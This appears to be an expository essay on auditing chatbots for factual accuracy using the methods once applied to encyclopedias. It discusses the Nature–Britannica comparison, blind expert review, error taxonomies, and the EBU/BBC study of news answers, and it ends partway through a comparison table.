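# Auditing language models as reference sources with the methods used on encyclopedias and reference desks

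## What an accuracy audit measures, and how a language model differs from an encyclopedia

A reference source is anything people consult for facts, such as an encyclopedia, a library reference desk or a chatbot. In an accuracy audit, somebody outside the source measures how often it is right, using a stated sample and a stated standard of truth. Librarians, journalists and scholars have audited encyclopedias and reference desks for decades, and chatbots now raise the same practical question of how to find out how often a source is wrong. A chatbot answers typed questions with the output of a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 42% of all American adults use chatbots to search for information.

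### The parts of an audit

One old error shows what an audit needs. The article on Galileo in the 1958 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* repeated the story that he dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, although Professor Lane Cooper had shown in 1935 that the story was fiction.

An auditor who wants to know how often the Britannica is wrong needs a sample, since nobody can check all of its roughly 42,000 articles. The auditor draws the sample from a sampling frame, the full list of topics or questions that could be chosen. For an encyclopedia, the list of its articles can be the frame. The auditor also needs a way to obtain each answer, which for a book means opening the right volume and writing down the edition.

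The standard of truth in an audit is the answer key, the set of answers that the auditor treats as correct. For the Galileo article, the key would contain Cooper's finding. An auditor in 1930, using the best scholarship of the day, might well have marked the story as correct, so an answer key can go out of date like an encyclopedia.

A grader, either a person or a program, then judges whether the text matches the key, which is not always straightforward. A review in The New York Review of Books pointed out in January 1964 that the *Columbia Encyclopedia* still contained the sentence "Some say that he demonstrated this from the Leaning Tower of Pisa." The sentence is literally true, because some people did say so. A strict grader would still count it as an error because it leaves the reader thinking that the story may be right, while a lenient grader would let it pass. Unless the auditor sets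 a rule for such cases beforehand, the result depends partly on who does the grading.

How an auditor counts errors matters as much. Suppose an auditor checks ten articles of 50 statements each and finds one false statement in every article. Then 100% of the articles contain an error, but only 2% of the statements are false. Both figures are correct, but a critic would quote the first and a publisher the second. Many auditors also sort errors using an error taxonomy, a fixed list of error types, often with grades of seriousness, so that a misspelt name counts for less than a wrong dose of a medicine.

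The last requirement is that the audit can be repeated. Another person can grade the same texts to show how far the result depends on the grader. The auditor can also ask the same fixed set of questions, known as a question panel, a year later to see whether the source has improved.

### Accuracy, completeness, coverage, grounding and abstention

People may call a reference source "unreliable" for several kinds of fault. Harvey Einbinder, an American physicist, spent years collecting faults in the Britannica, and his examples illustrate three of these kinds.

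Accuracy is the share of a source's statements that are true. The Britannica's article on the camel still said that camels store water in their humps, which is false. Completeness is how much of what matters about a topic the source includes. The Britannica's biography of Franklin Roosevelt stopped with his first term as president. A biography can be incomplete in this way without containing a false sentence. Coverage is whether the source deals with a topic at all. Einbinder found nothing in the Britannica on the French novelist André Malraux.

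The other two terms matter more for chatbots. Grounding is whether the sources an answer cites support what it states. Suppose a chatbot says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and links to a page that gives the bridge's length but no dates. The answer is accurate but ungrounded. A chatbot can also repeat a false statement from the page it cites, which makes the answer grounded but inaccurate.

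Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know, as when a chatbot asked for a village councillor's birthday replies that it has found no record of it. When a source abstains, its accuracy score depends on whether unanswered questions are counted. Suppose one source answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 57 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 70 right. The first is right in 95% of its answers but on only 57% of the questions. The second is right on more of the questions, but it gives 30 wrong answers compared with the first source's three. Which is the better reference source depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked, and an audit that reports a single percentage does not show this trade-off.

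### How reviewers judged encyclopedias before 2005

Encyclopedias were expensive, so libraries and families wanted advice before buying them. From 1930 until 1956, a committee of the American Library Association compiled a quarterly bulletin of reviews, the *Subscription Books Bulletin*, which then merged with the association's review journal, *Booklist*. General magazines and scientific journals also reviewed encyclopedias.

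The reviewers knew that they could not judge an entire encyclopedia. Morris Wolfe, in *Essays, New & Selected*, wrote of the Britannica's fifteenth edition, with its 43 million words in thirty volumes, that "there's probably no one living competent to assess an entire encyclopaedia". He checked how well the edition represented Canada. In The New York Review of Books in October 1963, a reviewer of the four-volume *Harper Encyclopedia of Science* wrote that articles in any encyclopedia vary greatly in coverage and soundness, so a few good ones do not guarantee that the rest are good. The reviewer also noted that a reviewer has had the work for only a month, which is too short a time to become familiar with it.

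The same reviewer saw that the choice of questions can decide the result. The reviewer argued that almost any reference work will give the same date of birth for the philosopher Whitehead, and that a better test of a science encyclopedia for lay readers was whether they could learn from it what DNA is and does. In any audit that compares sources, questions that every source answers correctly cannot show which sources are better.

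In practice, reviewers made spot checks. One review, which the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, compared two science encyclopedias by their numbers of entries and by particular articles. The McGraw-Hill volume had 7,700 entries and the Van Nostrand set 6,773, but Saturn took up one page in the McGraw-Hill and eleven in the Van Nostrand. This comparison is useful for judging coverage and completeness, but it doesn't show whether the eleven pages were correct. In American Scientist (1998), the reviewer of a nine-volume encyclopedia of human biology tested the editor's claim to a "complete overview" by first drawing up a list of 50 issues. Such a list is a small sampling frame of the reviewer's own, and it can reveal omissions that a person leafing through the volumes would easily overlook.

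Kenneth Kister, a professor of library science, made the spot check more of a standard procedure. Buttlar (1994), who reviewed his 1994 buying guide, *Kister's Best Encyclopedias*, reported that it contained about 750 reviews. For general encyclopedias, the guide included a "report card" that graded coverage, accuracy, recency and clarity on ten topics. The topics for the three large American sets included Galileo, heart disease, the composer Philip Glass, Uzbekistan and sexual harassment. None of the three sets had an article on sexual harassment. The ten topics therefore cannot all have come from the encyclopedias' own lists of articles, so Kister's test could catch omissions as well as mistakes.

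The *Encyclopedia Americana* averaged 95% on accuracy, and the Britannica and *Collier's Encyclopedia* averaged 92% each. The Americana received eight As, the Britannica eight As and a D, and Collier's seven As and a D. The whole three-point gap comes from one poor article in each of the lower-scoring sets, and with another ten topics the order could easily have been different. Kister recommended Collier's despite its lower accuracy score, mainly for its writing, presentation and ease of use.

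Einbinder used a different method. After reading the Galileo article, he began looking for more errors. He published his first results in magazine articles in 1960 and 1961, then wrote a book, *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964). Besides the camel and Roosevelt examples, he found an article on feathers that gave quill pens as their main use. In an appendix, he listed 666 articles in the 1963 edition that the publisher had carried over from editions published between 1875 and 1911. The January 1964 reviewer thought he had proved his case.

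Einbinder had not drawn a sample, so he had no error rate. According to Kirkus Reviews in its notice of the book, Robert Hutchins, the chairman of the Britannica's board, answered the magazine articles by pointing out that they concerned only 90 of the encyclopedia's 42,000 articles. That is about 0.2%, but it is not an error rate either. Calculating an error rate requires the total number of articles checked, including the sound ones, and the checker must have picked them without regard to whether they looked wrong. The count of 90 is consistent with a terrible encyclopedia, if Einbinder read 100 articles to find them, or an excellent one, if he read all 42,000 with equal care.

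The 666 old articles in the catalogue suggested that errors arose because the publisher habitually reprinted and trimmed old text where a new article was due. An error rate alone would not have revealed this cause. But to produce a measurement that others could compare with later ones, someone had to choose the sample before counting the errors, as the journal *Nature* did in 2005 when it had experts review 42 science entries from Wikipedia and the Britannica.

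### What changes when the text is generated

All these reviewers could assume that the article on Galileo existed before they opened the volume and was the same for every reader. A chatbot has no stored article on Galileo. Its language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The program picks one of the likelier pieces, in most products partly at random, adds it to the answer and calculates again. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers, one of which may be wrong.

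Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a source answers question *i* correctly each time it is asked. With *n* questions, the accuracy that the auditor wants to know is the average (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*. For a printed encyclopedia, every *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1 because the article is either right or wrong and doesn't change between readings, whereas for a chatbot *p*ᵢ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Two chatbots with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. Out of 100 questions, chatbot A might always answer the same 80 correctly and always fail on the other 20, while chatbot B has an 80% chance of being right on each question. If the auditor asks each question once, both score about 80. That is enough to estimate their average accuracy, but the auditor has to repeat the questions to tell the two patterns apart. In a second round, A fails on the same 20 questions, while B fails on about 20,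 only about four of which it also missed the first time. A user who asks B a question twice will often notice that the answers disagree, while A repeats its mistake.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. "Did Galileo drop weights from the Leaning Tower?" and "Why did Galileo drop weights from the Leaning Tower?" would send a reader of the Britannica to the same page. But the second question takes the false story for granted, and a chatbot may build its answer on it. Earlier messages in the conversation can change the answer too. An audit of printed articles would have had little reason to test for this, but Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the British fact-checking charity's plan for auditing leading models, includes consistency among its five criteria. A consistent model gives materially the same answer over time and when people ask in different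 ways. The other criteria are factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to a democracy.

The company can also change the product while its name stays the same. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* mentions that OpenAI rolled back an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, so an auditor who asked questions shortly before and shortly after the rollback was testing two versions. A company can also make changes without announcing them. The Britannica's publisher revised it piecemeal too, because a complete revision cost too much, but each edition stayed on library shelves, and anyone who doubted Einbinder could open the 1958 volumes. An old version of a chatbot may no longer be available to the public, so the auditor has to save every answer, with its date and the exact question, or nobody can check the audit later. Full Fact puts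 the same set of questions to the models every day and records the responses.

Finally, a chatbot may answer from memory or from a web search. When it answers from memory, the model relies on what it learned in training. Its knowledge ends at some date, and it may give a fluent but false answer on subjects about which it learned little. With a web search, the program fetches pages and the model writes an answer from them. The answer can then be up to date, but the system can also pick a poor page or misread a good one. For example, the same chatbot might name last year's holder of an office from memory and the current holder after a search. An auditor who does not record whether the chatbot searched cannot tell which process failed, and can measure grounding only when the answer cites sources.

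### Between a book and a reference desk

In several of these respects, a chatbot is more like a library reference desk than a book. A librarian composes an answer for the person asking, may know it already or look it up, and may answer the next person differently. A reference desk has no complete text to check, so its quality has to be tested by asking it questions. Researchers did this in unobtrusive tests, posing as ordinary users and asking questions whose answers they already knew.

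A chatbot is easier to test than a reference desk. An auditor can send it the same question, word for word, a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, whereas a librarian would notice the repetition. The chatbot's answers are also written, so the auditor can remove the product's name and give them to an expert, as with a page of an encyclopedia. An expert's verdict on a page of the Britannica applied to every copy of that edition, but a verdict on a chatbot's answer applies only to that answer. The auditor needs to collect enough other answers to draw a conclusion about the chatbot.

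A chatbot also has no list of articles to sample from. It will produce text on nearly anything, so a gap in its coverage usually appears as an abstention or, worse, an invented answer, rather than as a missing entry like the one for Malraux in the Britannica. An auditor could borrow an encyclopedia's list of articles, but this would miss much of what people ask. Americans told Pew Research Center that they also use chatbots for news, medical advice, and diet and fitness information. Their questions are often about matters too recent or too personal for an encyclopedia to cover.

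## Blind review by experts

A reviewer who knows that an article comes from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* may trust it more than the same article from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. In a blind review, the auditor therefore does not tell the reviewer which source a text came from. The best-known example is the journal *Nature*'s comparison of the two encyclopedias, published in December 2005. Britannica's publisher attacked it three months later, and most of the arguments in that dispute also apply to audits of chatbots.

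### How Nature compared the two encyclopedias

Jim Giles, a reporter at Nature, wrote the article with help from five colleagues. In *Nature's Flawed Study of Wikipedia's Quality* (2006), the technology writer Nicholas Carr pointed out that the article was a news story, not a research paper. Giles confirmed to him that it had not gone through the journal's usual peer review.

The news staff first chose 50 scientific topics, ranging from the kinetic isotope effect in chemistry to the plant family Meliaceae. They looked up each topic on both encyclopedias' websites and selected entries of similar length, sometimes trimming material such as reference lists. Length mattered because Nature was going to report errors per article, and a longer article has more statements that can be wrong, while a shorter one leaves more out.

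The staff then sent each pair of entries to one expert on the subject, without saying which entry came from which encyclopedia. They asked the experts to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. Since the same person read both entries, a strict expert would be strict with both encyclopedias.

Of the 50 experts, 42 returned usable reviews. The staff counted the errors the reviewers reported. They ignored some omissions that an expert considered critical but a typical reader would not miss. They also ignored bad phrasing unless it made the text much harder to understand.

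The final count was 162 errors for Wikipedia and 123 for Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Only eight of these errors were serious, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, and each encyclopedia had four of them.

According to *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica*, a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, Britannica had fewer errors in 22 article pairs, Wikipedia had fewer in ten, and the other ten were draws. If the two encyclopedias were equally accurate, and so equally likely to have fewer errors in each of the 32 decided pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that Britannica was more accurate on such topics.

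One pair of articles also had a large effect on the totals. Michael Gordin, a historian of science at Princeton, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev and eight in Britannica's. Without that pair, the gap between the encyclopedias shrinks from 39 errors to 28, and the averages become 3.5 errors per article for Wikipedia and 2.8 for Britannica.

### Britannica's objections and Nature's reply

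In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction. Nature (2006) rejected the demand the same month and later published a point-by-point answer.

Many of the objections concerned the texts Nature had sent out. The articles on Dolly the sheep and the physicist Stephen Wolfram came from Britannica's yearbooks, and the one on ethanol came from an encyclopedia for younger readers. The lipids reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. For the aldol reaction in organic chemistry, Nature's staff had joined passages from two Britannica articles with a linking phrase of their own.

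Nature answered that it had set out to compare the two websites, and that a search of Britannica's site returned results from all these publications. It had shortened entries from both encyclopedias and had combined articles only where Britannica's search engine returned two substantial ones on the same topic. It conceded that the combined text on the aldol reaction might have confused the reviewer. But two of the four inaccuracies in that text were factual errors unrelated to the merging.

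Britannica also complained that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer said that Britannica had misspelt the Italian town of Crotona, but Britannica's spelling, "Crotone", is the one the United States Board on Geographic Names prefers. Other supposed errors were matters of editorial judgement. The reviewer of the article on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, wanted the chemical equation, but Britannica thought a description in words was enough for general readers. Nature admitted that it had not checked the claims and that some might be wrong, but noted that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors.

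Britannica's third complaint was that the headline summary said Wikipedia "comes close to Britannica" in accuracy, although Wikipedia had a third more errors by Nature's own count. Nature replied that it considered four errors to three close, and that readers could see the figures and judge for themselves.

Britannica could not settle these points itself because Nature refused to hand over the full reviews. The reviewers had written in confidence, and almost all of them wanted to remain anonymous. Nature had published a list of every error it counted, so Britannica could dispute those errors, but nobody outside Nature could see what its staff had left off the list.

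Nature's main defence was that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from, so their honest mistakes would have affected both equally. It wrote that individual mistakes "will have averaged out".

### How far the defence holds

Let *w* and *b* be the average numbers of true errors per article in Wikipedia and Britannica. Suppose that reviewers catch a share *c* of these errors and wrongly report another *f* per article. On average, they will report *cw* + *f* errors for Wikipedia and *cb* + *f* for Britannica, a difference of *c*(*w* − *b*). The false reports cancel out, so Nature was right that they would not make the worse encyclopedia look better, as long as *c* and *f* are the same for both.

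But the false reports still inflate the averages, 3.9 errors per article for Wikipedia and 2.9 for Britannica, and distort the ratio between them. Suppose that 60 of Britannica's 123 errors were the reviewers' mistakes, and that they made another 60 such mistakes about Wikipedia. The true counts would then be 102 for Wikipedia and 63 for Britannica, or 2.4 and 1.5 per article. The gap would still be 39 errors, but Wikipedia would have 62% more errors than Britannica, not 32% more. So if Britannica was right about the unchecked claims, Nature's defence supports the ranking but makes "comes close" harder to justify.

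The reviewers may also have missed errors. If they caught only half, the true counts would be twice as high, and Nature had no way to tell how many they missed. "About three errors per article" therefore should not be quoted as Britannica's error rate, even for science, because it includes only the errors that these 42 reviewers reported and Nature's staff accepted.

The argument also assumes that both encyclopedias were treated the same way before and after the reviewers read them. An expert who sees 350 words out of 6,000 may report omissions that the rest of the article would have filled, and blinding does not prevent that. According to The Signpost, reviewers found no errors in four Wikipedia entries: lipids, punctuated equilibrium, quarks and the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar. Britannica contested how its own text was handled in three of these four pairs. It objected to the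 excerpts on lipids and punctuated equilibrium, and it stood by two dates in its Chandrasekhar article that the reviewer had called wrong. These objections do not prove that the excerpts were unfair, since Nature also shortened Wikipedia entries and said it took care not to count omissions that no summary could be expected to avoid. It would have been safer to set the rules for cutting before anyone looked at the texts.

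The tally raises a similar problem. Nature defended the blinding of the reviewers in its replies, but its staff decided which criticisms to count, and they had also picked the entries. Carr noted that outsiders could not tell whether the staff had discarded more criticisms of one encyclopedia than of the other. An auditor can easily avoid this doubt by labelling the texts with random codes and having someone without the key count the criticisms.

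Finally, each pair had only one reviewer, so Nature could not measure how much experts disagree. In Britannica's article on the Acheulean, a Stone Age tool industry, the reviewer reported a single error, the term "early *Homo sapiens*", and wanted *Homo heidelbergensis* instead. Britannica answered that specialists are divided over this classification, so a reviewer who accepted the original term might have found no error. Gordin reported 19 errors in the Mendeleev article, but the article may have been unusually bad or Gordin, who had written a book on Mendeleev, may have been unusually thorough. A second reviewer for even ten of the pairs would have given some idea of how much the error counts depend on the reviewer.

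### Grades instead of error counts

In December 2007, the German magazine *Stern* published a comparison of the German Wikipedia with Brockhaus, the leading commercial encyclopedia in Germany. A research service in Cologne graded entries on 50 subjects for correctness, completeness, currency and clarity. It used German school grades, in which 1 is the best and 6 the worst. The overall grade was a weighted average, with the largest weight on correctness. The Swiss teaching slides *Kompetente Nutzung der Wikipedia im Unterricht* (2017) reproduce the results:

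| Criterion | Weight | Wikipedia | Brockhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 40% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Completeness | 30% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Currency | 20% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Clarity | 10% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Overall | | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The Signpost's *Wikipedia dragged into German politics over Nazi images* (2007) reported that a Brockhaus spokesman called the test unfair because *Stern* had used the online edition, which had only half as many entries as the printed one. The objection has some merit, since completeness and currency account for about 0.8 of the one-grade gap. But Wikipedia also scored 0.7 of a grade better on correctness, which the size of the edition does not obviously explain.

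Grades let *Stern* cover qualities that *Nature* had left out, such as clarity, but they are harder to check than individual errors. *Nature* published the errors it found, so Britannica could look up how to spell Crotone. Brockhaus had little to check in a grade of 2.3 for correctness. The Signpost's report doesn't mention blinding, so the encyclopedias' reputations may have influenced graders who knew the sources.

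A pilot study by Epic, a British e-learning company, and the University of Oxford corrected several of these weaknesses. Casebourne, Davies and colleagues (2012) compared Wikipedia articles with those in other online encyclopedias: the Britannica in English, Enciclonet in Spanish, and Mawsoah and the Arab Encyclopaedia in Arabic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, commissioned and paid for the study.

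The study plan, as quoted by the library news site infoDOCKET, called for each student or academic to review two pairs of articles in their own field and native language without knowing the sources. They would rate the articles using a purpose-made survey and justify their ratings. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Seven years after Nature, pilot study compares Wikipedia favorably to other encyclopedias* (2012), two or three academic experts assessed each of the 22 articles in the sample. This is the main improvement on Nature's design, because the auditor can measure disagreement between experts who rate the same article.

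In English, Wikipedia did better than Britannica on accuracy, references and overall judgement, with little difference in style. The Spanish results were similar. In Arabic, the other encyclopedias scored higher on style, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The experts considered none of the encyclopedias very suitable for citing in academic work.

These results are weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, as the foundation itself acknowledged. The study spread 22 articles across three languages and four broad groups of disciplines, an average of fewer than two articles for each combination. The pilot is more useful as a trial of the method. Epic and Oxford also released the anonymised ratings, which gave other researchers something Nature had withheld from Britannica while protecting the reviewers' names.

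### Physicists judge six AI systems

Blind review can be applied to chatbots fairly directly. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) used it to compare answers about high-temperature superconductivity. The study dealt with the cuprates, copper compounds that carry electric current without resistance at much higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors do. After four decades of research, physicists still disagree about why.

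A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions. Some had a definite answer, such as the doping level (roughly, how many charge carriers chemists have added to the material) at which one of the compounds undergoes a certain electronic transition. Others asked for the evidence on a disputed theory. For one of these, the panel listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should include.

The researchers put the questions to six systems in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini could search the web. The other two worked from 1,726 experimental papers, which the researchers had collected mainly from the references in 15 review articles that the experts recommended. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user provides. The researchers built the other, which retrieved passages from the papers, had a Gemini model write an answer from them, and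 added relevant figures.

Nine experts then each graded the answers to some of the questions, with the product names hidden. They gave 2 for good, 1 for acceptable and 0 for bad on four criteria: balance between competing views, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and support by evidence. Two experts also graded the images from the custom system and Perplexity, the only systems that regularly supplied them. Guo and colleagues kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all the systems on that question and criterion. This prevented a strict expert from lowering one system's average more than another's, as the pairs did in Nature's comparison.

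NotebookLM came first for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Its lead over each of the four web-based systems was statistically significant on all three criteria. The closest were Gemini on comprehensiveness (*p* = 0.033) and Perplexity on evidence (*p* = 0.036), where *p* is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two systems were equally good.

The result for succinctness is less clear. The paper describes NotebookLM as marginally better than the web-based systems, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a summary by two of the paper's authors, calls it the least succinct of the six. The summary is probably right. One question in the paper asked for a concise answer, but the sample answer goes through three "perspectives" and an analysis of how they relate before a section headed "Concise Answer to the Query".

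Guo and colleagues concluded that systems with a curated library generally did better than systems that searched the open web. Venugopalan and Kim rank the custom system second overall, but its advantage is much weaker than NotebookLM's. On comprehensiveness, it did not differ significantly from any of the web-based systems. On evidence, the difference between the custom system and NotebookLM was far clearer (*p* ≈ 0.0000002) than the difference between ChatGPT and NotebookLM (*p* ≈ 0.01). Since the experts graded all the systems on the same questions, this almost certainly means that the custom system scored below ChatGPT on evidence, despite having the better library. Guo and colleagues attribute its lower text scores to its simple method of finding passages.

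The case for curated libraries therefore rests largely on NotebookLM, which had another advantage besides its library. The researchers had told it to write for a reader with a PhD in physics, to prefer experimental results and to summarise the major points of view. The experts then graded the answers partly on how well they presented different points of view. To separate the effect of the library from that of the instructions, the researchers would have had to give all six systems the same instructions.

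The study also did not measure accuracy the way Nature did. None of its criteria was simply whether the statements were true, and an answer could cover the important experiments and still include a false claim. For example, one of NotebookLM's answers cited neutron scattering as evidence about how electrons pair up in a cuprate. The experts marked this as false because neutron scattering does not probe that property and none of the cited papers mentioned it. The published averages show which system gave the best overview of the field, but not how many false statements to expect in an answer.

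### Recognising a source from its style

Blinded reviewers aren't told where a text comes from, but they may still work it out. The Signpost reported that several people raised this problem with Nature's comparison, because a reader could probably tell the two encyclopedias apart by their content. Some of Nature's reviewers found the Wikipedia entry they read badly organised and confusing. If a reviewer guesses that such an entry is from Wikipedia and searches it harder for mistakes, the extra errors count only against Wikipedia, and Nature's averaging argument fails.

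Chatbots are even easier to recognise. Each reviewer in Nature's encyclopedia comparison saw one pair of articles, but each superconductivity expert read six answers to each of a series of questions and had time to learn how the systems tend to answer. The sample answers in Guo and colleagues contain strong clues. One NotebookLM answer begins with a statement that it cannot give links because it received only excerpts, so a reader can infer that it is working from a supplied library. The custom system's answer ends with a list of numbered figures from the papers it cites. Such details can influence an expert who doesn't know the product's name. The experts helped to choose the library, so they might favour any answer that appears to draw on it. They might also let a good or bad impression of a system's earlier answers affect how they judge later ones.

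An auditor can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the source of each text after grading it. In a comparison of 42 pairs, reviewers who guessed at random would get about 21 right, and would get 28 or more right only about 2% of the time. With six systems, random guesses would be right one time in six. If the reviewers do better than chance, the auditor can compare the grades given by reviewers who guessed correctly with those given by the others. A large difference suggests that recognition affected the grading, although it could also mean that the worst answers were the easiest to identify. Guo and colleagues report no such check.

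It is better to remove the clues beforehand where possible. An auditor can delete product names and stock phrases such as offers of further help, turn headings and bullet points into plain paragraphs, and put all references into one format. The auditor can also send images to separate reviewers, much as Guo and colleagues graded them as a separate criterion. Giving each system a new random label for every question makes it harder for reviewers to follow one system through the test.

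Length is harder to deal with. If the auditor asks every system for about 200 words, the answers become more alike but are no longer what an ordinary user would have received. Cutting long answers afterwards repeats the problem with Nature's excerpts, because the auditor may cut a sentence that a reviewer then finds missing. Having a language model rewrite all the answers in one style is riskier still, because it may add an error or correct one. The auditor could instead leave the lengths alone and report errors per hundred words alongside errors per answer, though a reviewer may then recognise the system that always writes the most.

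Some normalisation also removes evidence the auditor needs. Without links, a reviewer can't judge whether the cited pages support an answer, and without headings, can't judge how easy the original was to use. To solve this, experts first judge the facts in the plain version, then review the original with its links and layout. Their first grades stay fixed, so the original's appearance can't change them.

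Other clues to a system's identity are in the content of its answers, so the auditor can't remove them without changing what is being tested. One system may habitually hedge or list three competing views where another gives a single answer. A system without web access may be recognizable because its answers miss last month's news.

### The limits of expert time

Nature asked each expert to read only two articles, which made it possible to recruit 42 people for 42 subjects. Guo and colleagues put 67 questions to six systems, which produced 402 answers for specialists in one small field to review. They call the work highly laborious and say the method does not scale to other fields or even to newer models.

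At ten minutes per answer, reading all 402 once would take 67 hours. Having two experts grade each answer, to measure disagreement, would double this to 134 hours. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the auditor may also want three answers to each question from each system, which would bring the total to 402 hours, or about ten working weeks. Few leading physicists will agree to that, so the auditor has to decide which of these checks to drop.

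The time experts need for grading also affects how current the results are. Guo and colleagues collected their answers in December 2024, the experts graded them in early 2025, and the journal published the paper in 2026. The researchers acknowledged that the evaluation was already out of date when they wrote it up. The questions and rubric can be reused to test newer systems, but experts have to read and grade each new system's answers.

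An auditor can save time by sending experts only the answers that need their knowledge. All six systems answered the question about the doping level satisfactorily, and an assistant with an answer key could have confirmed the number. But the false claim about neutron scattering needed a physicist, who could see that the method could not have measured what the answer said it did. With fewer answers to read, experts have time to grade some of them twice. Even if only a fifth of the answers get a second, independent grade, the auditor can estimate how often experts disagree, which neither Nature nor Guo and colleagues reported.

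## Classifying errors and weighing their seriousness

An auditor needs an error taxonomy to distinguish errors that a raw count treats as equal. Suppose an auditor finds one fault in each of three chatbot answers. The first answer dates a treaty to 1921 instead of 1922, an error that will rarely hurt anyone. The second recommends a painkiller without warning that people with stomach ulcers should avoid it, an omission that could put a reader in hospital. The third is correct, but the link it gives as evidence leads to a page that never existed, which leaves the reader with a true belief and no way to check it.

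### Nature's three types of error

Nature's reviewers looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and Giles (2005) added the three types together in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. Wikipedia's article on Mendeleev said he was the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th, and misdescribed how his work relates to that of the chemist John Dalton. Each mistake added one to the total, although only the one about Dalton would mislead a chemistry student.

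Encyclopædia Britannica complained that this method treated all mistakes equally and hid Wikipedia's larger number of fundamental faults. The complaint about the method is fair, but Nature's separate count of serious errors, four in each encyclopedia, does not support the claim about Wikipedia. Weighting would have made Wikipedia look better, because if a serious error counted ten times as much as any other, the gap would still be 39, but Wikipedia's total would be only about a quarter larger than Britannica's, not a third. Still, eight serious errors are too few to show whether Wikipedia has more of them, since an even split could easily occur by chance even if Wikipedia really had twice as many as Britannica.

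The boundaries between the types are also unclear. The reviewer of Britannica's article on Archimedes' principle objected that it used "floating" to mean "at rest". That could be a misleading statement or clumsy phrasing, which Nature's staff had decided to ignore in most cases. Nature acknowledged that turning the reviewers' comments into scores took "a modicum of judgement".

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

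The most complete error scheme yet applied to chatbots on a large scale comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For its BBC-led study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, which the BBC and the EBU had chosen from real audience searches. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, starting a new conversation for each question. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions without seeing the assistants' names. They judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day it was given.

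The journalists judged each answer on five criteria. Accuracy included the accuracy of direct quotations, and sourcing meant whether the cited pages supported the answer. Two other criteria were whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. The fifth, editorialisation, covered opinions or value judgements that the assistant had added and that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. On each criterion, the journalists rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor mistakes that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant mistakes that could.

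Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was a significant issue in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20%, context in 14%, and the distinction between opinion and fact in 6%. Among answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content, 6% had a significant issue with editorialisation.

These percentages add up to far more than 45% because one answer can fail on several criteria. If the five kinds of issue occurred independently, about 58% of answers would have at least one. The actual figure is 45%, so the issues tend to occur in the same answers.

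The 45% is the share of answers with at least one issue, not the share that were false. An answer with no link to a source counted towards it even if every sentence was true, and adding another criterion can only raise such a figure. The EBU's announcement of the results, *Largest study of its kind* (2025), obscures this distinction, because its full title gives 45% as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news. Among answers that referred to the broadcaster's content as a source, 15% reproduced it with a significant inaccuracy, which is a better measure of misrepresentation.

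The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and when the study came out the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on AI assistants. Removing the product names kept the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they knew that a machine had written every answer. Unlike Nature's study, which used Britannica, this one had no human-written texts for comparison. The EBU concedes that all news organisations make errors of this kind. If the organisers had mixed some of the broadcasters' own explanatory articles in with the answers, they could have shown how often journalists find a significant issue in articles written by other journalists.

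The figures are also old, given how quickly these products change. When the study appeared in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% in July 2026, when the answers behind it were more than a year old.

### How the criteria change the ranking

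The EBU published the number of ratings for each assistant, so we can compare the assistants on one criterion at a time. The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant issue. The percentages for quotations include only answers that contained a quotation.

| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
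| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotations | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

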